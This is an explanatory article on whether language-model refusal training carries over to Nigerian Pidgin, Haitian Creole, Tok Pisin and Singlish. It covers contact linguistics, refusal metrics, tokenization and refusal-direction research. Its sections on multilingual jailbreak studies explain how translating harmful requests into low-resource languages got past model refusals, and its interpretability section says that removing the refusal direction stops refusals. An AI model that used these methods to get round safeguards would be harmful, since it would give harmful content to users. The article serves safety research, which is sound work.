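# Whether AI safety training holds in creoles, pidgins and dialect continua

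## Contact languages, dialect continua and how models learn to refuse

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to write from a huge body of text. Before release, developers put it through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and keep harmful content out of its replies. Most of the training examples are in English. Many users write in other languages, and a good number of them use one that has no agreed spelling, isn't used in schools and has a vocabulary that partly resembles English or French. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether refusals learned in English carry over when the same request comes in Nigerian Pidgin, Haitian Creole, Tok Pisin or Singlish, or in a dialect far from the written standard. Direct evidence on creoles is thin, and much of the argument so far relies on other low-resource languages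 (those with little text online), such as Yoruba and Swahili.

### Pidgins, creoles and continua

A contact language arises where people with no common language have to communicate, such as in a port or on a plantation. The main kinds are pidgins and creoles. By the usual distinction, people use a pidgin as a second language, and it becomes a creole once children grow up speaking it. Language names do not always follow this distinction. Hawaiian Pidgin is by definition a creole, as the linguistics blog post *Singlish* (2016) points out, and so is Nigerian Pidgin for its millions of native speakers.

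The lexifier is the language that supplied most of a pidgin or creole's vocabulary, such as English for Nigerian Pidgin and Tok Pisin or French for Haitian Creole. It supplied much less of the grammar, so an English speaker can recognise every word of a Nigerian Pidgin sentence and still misread it. The survey chapter on Nigerian Pidgin in the *Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures* (APiCS) includes the sentence *À si mòto*, which can mean "I saw a car", "I saw the car" or "I saw some cars". *Mek*, from English "make", comes before the subject and marks a subjunctive, while *finish* after a verb marks the action as complete.

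In some places, speech varies gradually between a creole and its lexifier. In Jamaica, the standard example, it ranges from "I am eating" through forms such as "me eating" to *mi a nyam*. Linguists call this range a post-creole continuum. The end nearest the lexifier is the acrolect, the farthest end is the basilect, and the middle is the mesolect. Most speakers can use much of the range and shift along it depending on whom they are talking to. A dialect continuum also varies gradually, but without the creole history. Speakers of neighbouring varieties of Arabic understand each other easily, but a Moroccan and an Iraqi who keep to their home dialects may struggle.

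Jamaican speech ranges from Creole to English with no clear boundary, so a test "in Jamaican" samples only part of that range, and the result may not hold a little further along it. Nigerian Pidgin is more clearly distinct from English. It varies a great deal, from the "deep" speech of the cities of Warri and Sapele to a campus version that draws on Standard English, but APiCS reports no sign of it merging into English, and Nigerians perceive it as a separate language.

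### Four languages

Nigerian Pidgin is by far the largest of the four. APiCS puts it at over 75 million speakers, based on at least half of a Nigerian population of 150 million. The population is now over 200 million, so the figure is probably low. The language has no official recognition, no sanctioned role in schools and no standard spelling system. Ofulue (2017), in *Sociocultural Perspectives on Orthographic Practices*, described the spellings in use as highly variable. *Conventionalization and variation in computer-mediated communication*, which combines a corpus of online writing with a survey of Nigerians, found that some words have nevertheless settled into a conventional spelling without any authority fixing one, and that people tend to judge that spelling correct. The spelling of other words still varies freely.

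Almost everyone in Haiti, more than 11 million people, speaks Haitian Creole. The 1987 constitution made it an official language alongside French, and the state had adopted an official spelling a few years earlier. That spelling follows Haitian pronunciation, which obscures the French origin of much of the vocabulary. For example, *de l'eau* ("some water") has become *dlo*.

Tok Pisin is an official language of Papua New Guinea, with around four million speakers by common estimates. Most of them learned it as a second language, but more and more children in the towns grow up with it, so it is a pidgin for some speakers and a creole for others. Bible translations and the newspaper *Wantok* have spread a fairly uniform spelling, in which "house" is *haus* and "government" is *gavman*.

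Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, has nearly 4 million speakers, according to *Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)* in eWAVE, an electronic atlas of varieties of English. It is not an official language, although English is one of Singapore's four, and the government has discouraged it for decades. The annual Speak Good English Movement began in April 2000, but the government later came to accept Singlish as a cultural marker for many Singaporeans (National Library Board, 2010). Singlish has no official spelling. Most of its words look like ordinary English, but some are borrowed from Hokkien and Malay, and APiCS places it on a continuum with standard English.

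Linguists disagree about whether Singlish is a creole. Nobody has found a pidgin it could have developed from. Before independence, Singaporeans of different origins mostly spoke a simplified Malay to one another, and the linguist John Platt argued in 1975 that Singlish developed in schools, where children brought features of their home languages into the English they were learning. He called it a "creoloid". Other linguists have since widened "creole" to cover languages that arose through rapid language shift, with no pidgin stage. APiCS includes Singlish, but *Singlish* notes that the atlas's editors had no clear criteria for inclusion and chose contact languages that interested linguists. Singlish is a contact language on any of these views, which is enough for the study of refusal.

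### How developers teach a model to refuse

Safety training usually has two stages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) outline both in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, then apply them to Hausa, a major West African language. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests together with the replies they want, which for harmful requests are refusals, and train the model to make such replies more probable.

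Preference training comes next. Here each request has two replies, one marked as better, and for a harmful request the better one is typically the refusal. Some developers train a second model to score replies and then optimise against its scores. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, works on the pairs themselves by minimising this quantity, averaged over all of them:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(w|x) / p₀(w|x) ) − log( p(l|x) / p₀(l|x) ) ] )

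Here x is the request, w the preferred reply and l the rejected one. The model in training assigns a reply the probability p, and a frozen copy from before this stage assigns it p₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer. The formula has no term for language, so if the pairs contain no Tok Pisin, the model learns to refuse in Tok Pisin only as far as its training in other languages carries over.

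The training examples that teach models to refuse seldom include creoles. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, found that most safety training data centre on English or Chinese. They also looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but the developers of only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Companies may do more than they report, but the unreported work is unlikely to cover creoles.

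### Measuring refusal

Researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, N in all, and count what comes back. Five measures recur, and Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, a test of six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, give formulas for most of them:

- Refusal rate = refused requests / N
- Compliance rate = 1 − refusal rate
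- Harmful-answer rate = requests that got a harmful reply / N
- Comprehension rate = replies that show the model understood / N
- Safety gap = harmful-answer rate in the language − harmful-answer rate in English

An invented example shows how they come apart. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in a creole.

| | English | Creole |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 20 |
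| Harmful reply | 15 | 10 |
| Relevant but harmless reply | 5 | 0 |
| Garbled or off-topic reply | 0 | 70 |
| Refusal rate | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Compliance rate | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Harmful-answer rate | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Comprehension rate | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The model understood only 30 of the creole requests and gave harmful answers to 10 of them, or a third, compared with 15 in 100 in English. Yet the safety gap is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, which makes the model look slightly safer in the creole. In a real evaluation, Anyanwu and colleagues measured a gap of −0.35 in Yoruba for Aya 101, a model built to cover 101 languages, and attributed it to a comprehension rate of 0.28.

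A high refusal rate can be misleading too. Lemofouet and colleagues gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any Hausa training, and recorded a refusal rate of 100%. An automated judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low in linguistic quality, and on inspection the model often had not engaged with the Hausa at all. For safety, the judge could label a reply only safe or unsafe, so gibberish counted as safe.

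The comprehension rate also has a weakness, because a bare refusal shows little of what the model understood. In the Nigerian study, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, refused 47% of the English prompts and scored only 0.50 for comprehension in English, a language it plainly knows. Annotators probably gave its stock refusals no credit. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused even more often but scored 0.98, so the effect depends on how a model words its refusals, and comparing comprehension between models needs some care.

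Many papers report an "attack success rate", but the definition varies. Anyanwu and colleagues use it for the harmful-answer rate, while Lemofouet and colleagues use it for the compliance rate (one minus the refusal rate). For the invented creole above, the same 100 replies would give an attack success rate of 10% under the first definition and 80% under the second.

### Where the question came from

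The general idea comes from *Jailbroken*, in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why users could still get safety-trained models to answer requests they should refuse. One of their two explanations was "mismatched generalization". Safety training covers far less than the enormous and varied body of text from which a model learns its abilities, so there are kinds of input that the model can handle but has never learned to refuse. They doubted that larger models would fix this, since a larger model gains still more abilities that safety training doesn't cover.

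Low-resource languages seemed to be such a place, and two teams tested them within months. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful instructions into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model engaged with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, but in four low-resource languages the share ranged from 16% in Guarani to 53% in Zulu. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions that got through in at least one of those four languages, so it measures the success of an attacker who tries each in turn, not the success rate in any single language. About two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were neither refusals nor usable answers, an early sign that the results partly reflected how well the model understood the language.

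In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also considered users with no harmful intent who meet weaker safeguards when they write in their own language. Native speakers translated 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe replies rose from 4.3% in the high-resource languages to 14.9% in the low-resource ones, and GPT-4's rose from 3.6% to 10.2%. Both models stayed below 1% in English.

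The averages are well below those of Yong and colleagues, but the two teams chose different languages and prompts. Where their tests overlap, the results are surprisingly close. For GPT-4 in Bengali, one team found 13.3% and the other 12.7%.

These results are out of date, since the models are several generations old and simply translating a request is much less likely to get past the refusals of newer commercial models. Neither team tested a creole. It is still useful to ask why translation weakened refusal when the meaning of the request stayed the same.

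### Three accounts and their predictions

On the wording account, refusal depends on the words and spellings that appeared in safety training. This is more a suspicion than a worked-out theory, but some findings lend it support. The 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues cites work in which models stayed safe in standard Arabic script but failed when the Arabic was in Latin letters, as many people type it. If the account is right, models should refuse more reliably in creoles that look more like English. Refusal should hold up well in Singlish, less well in Nigerian Pidgin, and worse again in Tok Pisin, where *gavman* does not look like "government". It should be least reliable in Haitian Creole, and that language's official spelling should not help. Respelling a request should make refusal less likely even when the model reads the new spelling perfectly, and models should wrongly refuse harmless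 requests that contain alarming words.

On the meaning account, a model will refuse a harmful request in any language if it recognises the intent, so refusal fails only where comprehension fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) support this account in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They studied the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ, and found that one taken from English also governs refusal in other languages. However, harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English. If the account is right, the ranking of the four languages should follow how well the model understands them, and Haitian Creole, with its settled spelling, could easily rank above Tok Pisin. Respelling a request should not weaken refusal as long as the model still understands it.

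A model may recognise the topic of a request but miss its intent, and so give a relevant, harmful reply without understanding what it was for. Unless researchers check comprehension request by request, they can explain almost any failure to refuse this way. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes such a check, in which models had to summarise the harmful goal in English. Four models of modest size recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests, but between 10.0% and 48.4% from requests in four lower-resource languages. Because models can miss the goal of so many requests, a low refusal rate alone is poor evidence that safety training failed to transfer.

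On the weak-link account, the model detects the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages, none of them a creole. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. A measure of harmfulness built from high-resource languages still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones, although the scores were lower. The account also fits evidence in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) that detecting harm and writing a refusal involve different directions in different layers of a model.

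This account does not rank the four languages. It predicts that a model can fail to refuse requests it demonstrably understood, which the meaning account rules out, and that strengthening the internal signal should restore refusal. Respelling could also lower refusal under this account, if an unfamiliar spelling weakens the signal. In that case, it is hard to distinguish this account from the wording account using replies alone. The two differ in whether the model still detects the harm internally when it fails to refuse. Researchers can check this in models with downloadable weights, but for most commercial chatbots they have only the replies.

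## How well models read creoles, pidgins and unstable spelling

On all three accounts, a model first has to read the request. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and the model works with a list of numbers for each token. An unfamiliar spelling changes which tokens the model receives, before any question of harm comes up.

### From spelling to tokens

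Most developers build a model's vocabulary, the set of possible tokens, with byte-pair encoding or a close relative. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) demonstrates the method on the phrase "she shakes shoes". The method starts from single letters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, here "s" and "h", and adds "sh" to the vocabulary as a new token. It then repeats the step, joining "sh" to the space before it and "e" to "s", so "shakes" ends up as "sh", "a", "k" and "es". Many current vocabularies hold between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. Most of the text used to build them is English, so common English words become single tokens, while strings that are rare in that text stay split into fragments.

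Fragments can still be useful if each carries some meaning, as they would if "unrelated" were split into "un", "relat" and "ed". Creole spellings often break in less helpful places. The table below shows how a tokenizer might split three harmless pieces of text. The Nigerian Pidgin, which means "he gave them the money because", comes from *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2024). The Haitian, which means "What do you think of the food I cooked today?", comes from *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (Clervilsson and Guo, 2026). Native speakers wrote it with *Saw* and *jodia* as single words, where the official spelling has *Sa w* and *jodi a*. The Tok Pisin, which means "stay close to me at all times", comes from *The University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission* (Merx, Thieberger and Vylomova, 2026). The splits are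 illustrative, since each family of models has its own tokenizer.

| Language and spelling | Illustrative split | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin, near English | im · give · dem · di · money · bec · os | 6 | 7 |
| Nigerian Pidgin, by sound | im · g · iv · dem · di · mon · i · b · ik · os | 6 | 10 |
| Haitian Creole, official | Sa · w · pan · se · de · man · je · m · wen · k · wit · j · odi · a | 9 | 14 |
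| Haitian Creole, as written | Saw · pan · se · de · man · je · m · wen · k · wit · j · od · ia | 7 | 13 |
| Tok Pisin | st · ap · kl · ost · u · want · aim · mi · ol · get · a · ta · im | 6 | 13 |

Some of the short pieces are misleading because they match English words. *Saw* is one, and *wantaim*, which means "with", could split into "want" and "aim". The model has to infer from the surrounding tokens that none of these has its English meaning.

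Published counts also suggest that English-like spelling keeps the number of tokens down. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured tokens per word. With OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer, English needed 1.22 tokens per word on general text. Nigerian Pidgin news text needed only 3% more tokens per word than English, while Yoruba from the same news collection needed about twice as many. The Pidgin in that collection keeps many English spellings, such as *suppose* and *things*, so the 3% may not hold for people who spell by sound.

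In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted tokens in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Regional and overseas languages of France, including creoles, needed roughly 1.6 to 3.3 times as many tokens as English. In a separate test on news, French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many. Serval treats the regional figures as rough estimates because the study did not verify that the translations match the English sentence by sentence. Haitian Creole probably still falls within the regional range.

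Somide's ratio compares tokens per word, while Serval's compares total tokens for the same content, so the two are not interchangeable. In the table above, the official Haitian spelling has one more token than the joined spelling but fewer tokens per word (1.6 against 1.9), because its extra spaces split the text into more words.

A high token count does not by itself mean that a model understands a language poorly. Somide compared the token counts of 15 African languages with the average accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three benchmarks and found practically no correlation (0.04). Wolof uses only 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, yet GPT-4o scored 37% in it, compared with 59% in Amharic, which uses 7.4 times as many. Somide attributes accuracy mainly to how much text in a language the model was trained on. However, Serval cites research on 16 African languages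 that found lower accuracy where words break into more tokens, so the question is still open. Somide's 15 languages did not include Nigerian Pidgin.

### Spelling by sound

Writers of Nigerian Pidgin can stay close to English spelling or move well away from it. *Modeling Orthographic Variation Improves NLP Performance for Nigerian Pidgin* (Lin, Scholman and colleagues, 2024) compares a Bible translation, religious magazines and transcripts of conversation. Writers swap letters that stand for similar sounds (*carry*, *karry*), simplify letter pairs (*thing*, *tin*), write endings as they sound (*trouble*, *trobol*) and drop silent letters (*different*, *difren*). Several of these changes can affect one word. In the magazines, *because* occurs 1,504 times and *bikos* 1,613 times. In the transcripts, *because* occurs 243 times and *bikos* never.

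The number of changed letters is a poor measure of how similar two spellings are to a human reader. Turning *because* into *bikos* takes five single-letter edits, while turning it into *cause* takes only two. But on the pronunciation measure that Lin and colleagues used, *bikos* is much closer to *because*, with a distance of 0.65 compared with 1.32 for *cause*. A person who reads *bikos* aloud will hear "because", but a tokenizer receives only the letters, so the model must learn the connection from seeing both spellings in similar contexts.

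Lin and colleagues tested whether such examples help by adding text from other sources and artificial respellings to their training data. Translation into English improved by 1.4 points on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, and sentiment detection improved by 2.1 points. These gains are small, and some may come from the additional text rather than the respellings, but they suggest that unfamiliar spelling had hurt the models' performance.

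Haitian Creole and Tok Pisin are normally spelled by sound, so a French speaker could recognize *manje* (French *manger*), or an English speaker *klostu* ("close to"), more easily by ear than a model can from the letters. But a settled spelling gives the model the same string every time, and with enough Haitian text it can learn *manje* as a word in its own right.

English-like spelling also has the drawback of suggesting the English meaning. Nigerian writers partly avoid this problem. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people tend to keep the English spelling where a word has kept its English meaning, and to respell words whose meaning has changed, such as *don*, from "done", which marks a completed action. The respelling is a clue to the meaning, provided the model has seen it often enough.

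### Two written forms of Nigerian Pidgin

Adelani and colleagues built a test set called WARRI to find out which of Pidgin's written forms models can handle. The BBC opened a Pidgin news site in 2017 for readers across West Africa. Its style, which the researchers call West African Pidgin English, stays close to English in vocabulary and word order. The Pidgin Wikipedia, started in 2022, uses a form that the researchers call Naija and consider closer to everyday Nigerian speech. For "Two persons in the car were injured", the BBC style has *Two pesin in di car dey injured*, and the Wikipedia style has *Na wund di two pesin get for di moto*.

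WARRI has two parts, each with 500 test sentences. For the first, bilingual speakers translated BBC sentences into English. For the second, a bilingual speaker translated Wikipedia sentences into English, and a professional translator then translated the English into the BBC's written form, so this part has the same content in both written forms. The BBC-style version and the English share 80% of their combined distinct words, while the Wikipedia version and the English share 52%.

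The team had GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 translate in both directions. They scored the results with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference. The second column below scores the untranslated Pidgin text against the English, which is roughly what a model would score by copying its input. The other columns are for GPT-4o.

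| Test sentences | Copying the input | Pidgin to English | English to Pidgin, no examples | English to Pidgin, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 65.2 | 78.8 | 72.3 | 79.6 |
| Wikipedia content in BBC style | 73.4 | 83.6 | 74.8 | 83.1 |
| Wikipedia content in Naija | 51.3 | 68.9 | 51.7 | 54.7 |

GPT-4o translated BBC style into English better than it translated Naija, but much of that lead comes from BBC style being closer to English. On the Wikipedia sentences in Naija, GPT-4o scored almost 18 points more than the source text would score if copied unchanged, compared with only 10 points more on the same content in BBC style. The comparison is rough because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. Still, GPT-4o clearly understood a good deal of Naija that does not look like English.

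GPT-4o was much weaker at writing Naija. When the prompt gave no examples, its translations scored barely higher than the English sentences would have if left untranslated. Five sample translations added 3 points in Naija and more than 8 in BBC style. In one sentence, GPT-4o wrote *everything*, *suppose* and *different* where the Naija reference has *evritin*, *sopos* and *difren*. With five examples, it switched to *tok* and *moni* but kept *suppose*. The Llama models also did far better in BBC style. Adelani and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of text online, which they put at 160,000 sentences in the BBC variety and 25,000 in Naija.

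They conclude that generative AI operates only on the BBC variety. The writing scores fit that conclusion well, but it is too strong for reading. It is unclear how many people write like the Pidgin Wikipedia. Its contributors told the researchers that they follow spelling rules recommended by linguists, but research cited by Lin and colleagues found that Nigerians online commonly keep English spellings for English words. An ordinary message to a chatbot may therefore be easier for a model to read than a Wikipedia sentence.

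### Translation tests across the creoles

For most other creoles, the evidence on comprehension comes from machine translation. *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022) describes an early experiment from 2021 with Haitian Creole, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin. The researchers tried to make their language models more robust by using data from each creole's "parent" languages, but ordinary training on the creole alone worked best. Those models were tiny by today's standards, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model that knows English automatically understands Nigerian Pidgin.

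In 2024, CreoleVal, a collection by Lent and colleagues, broadened testing to eight language tasks and up to 28 creoles, though Clervilsson and Guo point out that it relies heavily on biblical text for some of them. It came with CreoleM2M, a model that translates between English and 26 creoles. *Kreyòl-MT* (2024) then assembled translations for 41 creoles and trained a model on them. The project found about 5.9 million previously published sentence pairs for Haitian Creole and about 28,000 for Jamaican, but it had only a few hundred pairs for several others, such as Bahamian Creole.

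*Findings of the First Shared Task for Creole Language Machine Translation* (Robinson, Bizon Monroc and colleagues, 2025) compared Kreyòl-MT and CreoleM2M on Mauritian Creole. When translating into English, Kreyòl-MT scored 46.3 on chrF++ and CreoleM2M scored 33.5. The test sentences came from Kreyòl-MT's own collection, which probably helped that model. Merx and colleagues measured a smaller lead for Kreyòl-MT, 37.7 against 32.2, on a broad set of Tok Pisin sentences from another source.

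Some scores from this period are far too high. Robinson and colleagues found that one version of Kreyòl-MT had trained on part of the test data. On sentences it had not seen, its score for translating into English fell from 93.7 to 56.5 for Cape Verdean Creole and from 82.8 to 37.2 for the creole of São Tomé. The test with unseen sentences was also slightly harder, because the organisers had added sentences they had earlier left out as too noisy or the wrong length, but memorised answers must account for most of a fall that large. The organisers also found that translation into a creole tended to be worse than translation out of one.

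General-purpose models have since overtaken these systems at reading. In September 2026, Merx and colleagues tested Google's commercial Gemini 3.5 Flash and its open 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 without any extra training. One of their test sets contains 300 sentences of transcribed speech in each of two closely related languages, Tok Pisin and Solomon Pijin. The last row is the translation model that Merx and colleagues trained for the purpose.

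| chrF++ on transcribed speech | Tok Pisin to English | English to Tok Pisin | Solomon Pijin to English | English to Solomon Pijin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreoleM2M | 26.1 | 32.8 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| Kreyòl-MT | 29.7 | 36.3 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 | 46.5 | 37.1 | 51.4 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.0 | 41.0 | – | – |
| Merx and colleagues' model | 53.9 | 47.7 | 55.6 | 44.0 |

Scores for English output and creole output are on different scales, so it is better to compare models on the same output language. Gemma 4 scored 20 points above CreoleM2M at reading Solomon Pijin, but the two were level at writing it. In Tok Pisin, Gemma 4 again led by about 20 points at reading, but by only 4 at writing.

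chrF++ can give a low score to a translation that has the meaning right, so a score of around 50 may not mean that a model translates poorly. An earlier version of the Melbourne model translated the Tok Pisin phrase in the table of tokens as "always by my side", while the reference has "stay close to me at all times". The two mean nearly the same but share few sequences of letters. chrF++ can also score a bad translation too highly. Dropping the word "not" loses very few points but reverses the meaning of the sentence, which would matter a great deal in a request that a model ought to refuse.

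A model's performance also depends on the kind of text it was trained on. Most of the Tok Pisin training data that Merx and colleagues could collect was religious, and their model did poorly on speech until they added about 10,000 transcribed sentences in Tok Pisin and smaller numbers in the two related languages. Its score for translating spoken Tok Pisin into English then rose from 36.1 to 53.9, while its score on other text hardly changed. A model that can handle a Bible verse or a news report may therefore do much worse with a hurried message, and requests to chatbots rarely resemble religious text.

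Recent evidence on Haitian Creole is mostly about how well models write it. Clervilsson and Guo asked models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters for short stories in English and Haitian Creole. The English stories were coherent, but most of the models, including some that reportedly support Haitian Creole, struggled to write more than a few coherent sentences in it. The larger models they could test had similar trouble. Mistral's models did best, so the researchers used two of them to fill in blanks in Haitian sentences, for example with the name of a dish or a festival. The models sometimes mixed up French and Haitian place names, and the medium model often spelled the same name in different ways. The story test was only a preliminary check, and filling in the blanks tests knowledge of Haiti as much as knowledge of the language. Still, the models had this much trouble even though Haitian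 Creole has an official spelling and millions of sentence pairs.

None of these recent tests includes all four of Nigerian Pidgin, Haitian Creole, Tok Pisin and Singlish, and scores from different test sets can't be used to rank languages. If the meaning account is right, models should refuse harmful requests more reliably in languages they understand better, but there is not yet a ranking of how well they understand these four to test that prediction.

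### Why reading matters more than writing for refusal

Writing a creole or pidgin demands more of a model than reading it. Solomon Pijin has both *bilong* and *blong*, and a model that knows either spelling, or can guess from context, will understand the sentence. It can also miss a word or two and still get the gist, and when it translates into English, it writes in the language it was trained on most. To write Pijin, it must choose one spelling for every word, get the grammar right without help from English, and avoid substituting much more common English words. GPT-4o's *suppose* and *everything* are examples of this substitution, and the French place names in Haitian sentences show the same tendency with French.

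Low writing scores also partly reflect disagreement about spelling. Merx and colleagues raised the score for writing Solomon Pijin by 7.7 points by respelling the English loanwords in the training data, such as "first" as *fas* and "change" as *senis*. When they added more religious text, which has *bilong* where the reference translations have *blong*, the score fell by 3.6 points, although Pijin speakers understand both spellings. A model with a low score may therefore be writing readable Pijin that is spelled differently from the reference translations.

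To refuse a harmful request, a model needs to understand it but doesn't need to write the language well. A refusal of a Tok Pisin request still works if it is in English or clumsy Tok Pisin. Refusal therefore depends on reading, which models do better than writing in these languages. Poor writing offers little protection, because a model that understands a harmful request can answer it in English.

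A model can also refuse a prompt without understanding it, as Qwen2.5 apparently did with the Hausa prompts of Lemofouet and colleagues, but it will then refuse harmless requests too. Recognising the topic isn't enough to identify a harmful request either. The topic is usually clear from the nouns that a creole shares with its lexifier, but the intent may depend on a verb or grammatical marker that the model interprets less reliably. Translation scores give such verbs and markers no special weight, so good scores on news and Wikipedia sentences make it plausible, but not certain, that a model can recognise a harmful request in Nigerian Pidgin.

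## Whether the refusal mechanism inside a model is shared across languages

A model that has understood a harmful request in Nigerian Pidgin still has to refuse it. Refusals learned in English should carry over to Pidgin if safety training builds one mechanism for every language, but not if it teaches a separate response for each. Researchers can look for a shared mechanism in models with downloadable weights, and most of them have done so by studying the refusal direction.

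### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. The three models discussed most often below, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, have 32, 28 and 42 layers respectively. After each layer, the model has a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for every token. The numbers work like coordinates, so requests that the model treats as similar end up close together.

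To find the direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record the activation at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests)

The result, r, points from the harmless requests towards the harmful ones. Researchers usually read the activation at one of the formatting tokens that follow the user's text and open the model's turn. As *COSMIC* (2025) explains, activations there reflect less of a request's particular content, and the model is about to generate the first word of its reply. Each combination of layer and token position gives a different r. Researchers try removing each candidate from the activations and keep the one whose removal lowers refusal most while changing the model's other behaviour little.

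The method became standard after *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which covered English. Removing the direction stopped chat models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the direction helps cause refusals. In a control experiment on Llama, Wang and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction cut the model's refusal rate in English from 99% to 2%, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed (68.5 to 68.0). Removing two other candidate directions left the refusal rate at 100% and 55%.

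### Refusal as a threshold

These results suggest a simple model of refusal. Give each request a score, the projection of its activation h onto the direction r:

s = (h · r) / |r|

h · r means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and |r| is the length of the vector r. The model refuses when s reaches some threshold τ.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong in another language. Suppose harmless English requests average (1, 0), harmful ones average (4, 4), and the threshold is 4. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the score of a point (x, y) is 0.6x + 0.8y. The last column gives the gap between a language's harmful and harmless scores as a share of the gap in English.

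| | Harmless average | Harmful average | Harmless score | Harmful score | Share of English gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | 0.6 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Language A | (2, 0) | (5, 3) | 1.2 | 5.4 | 84% |
| Language B | (1, −1) | (3, 2) | −0.2 | 3.4 | 72% |
| Language C | (5, −1) | (8, −3) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4% |

In language A, the average harmful request passes the threshold and the model refuses it. In language B, the average harmful request falls just short. The model still tells harmful from harmless requests in B almost as well as in English, but all the scores are lower. Adding 1 to every score would fix this, since harmful requests would rise to 4.4 and harmless ones only to 0.8.

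The same remedy would fail in C. Adding 2 would bring harmful requests to 4.4 and harmless ones to 4.2, so the model would refuse nearly everything. The two groups in C are 3.6 units apart, but the line between them is almost at right angles to the English direction. The model might represent harm in some other way in C, or the gap might only reflect that the two sets of requests are about different things.

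Individual requests vary around these averages, so a real language like B would have a middling refusal rate rather than zero. Refusal in real models also involves more than one score and one threshold. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each has a distinct direction but all share a common core. Work summarised in *Minionese* (2026) found that harm detection also has its own direction, located at the end of the user's text, just before the refusal direction. The threshold model is still useful for interpreting the multilingual studies because nearly all of them measure some version of s.

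### Languages in which models already refuse

Wang and colleagues machine-translated one set of harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, so the content was the same in all 14. They measured compliance on 572 harmful requests per language and computed a silhouette score, which compares how tightly the harmful and harmless activations cluster with how far apart the clusters are. A score near 0 means the clusters overlap, and the maximum is 1. Results for five of the languages are below.

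| | Llama: compliance | Llama: separation | Qwen: compliance | Qwen: separation | Gemma: compliance | Gemma: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

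The main result is that a direction taken from English controlled refusal in all the languages the researchers call safety-aligned, meaning those in which the model refuses reliably. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai did the same. Removing any one of these three raised compliance to nearly 90% or above in the other safety-aligned languages. The directions were also roughly parallel. These results would be hard to explain if the model had learned to refuse separately in each language, especially since Thai and German use different scripts and share little vocabulary.

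*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It identifies the neurons (individual units in the network) that matter for safety in each language, then picks out those that a less-resourced language shares with English. Switching off these shared neurons, which are only a subset of the language's safety neurons, caused a disproportionate rise in harmful answers.

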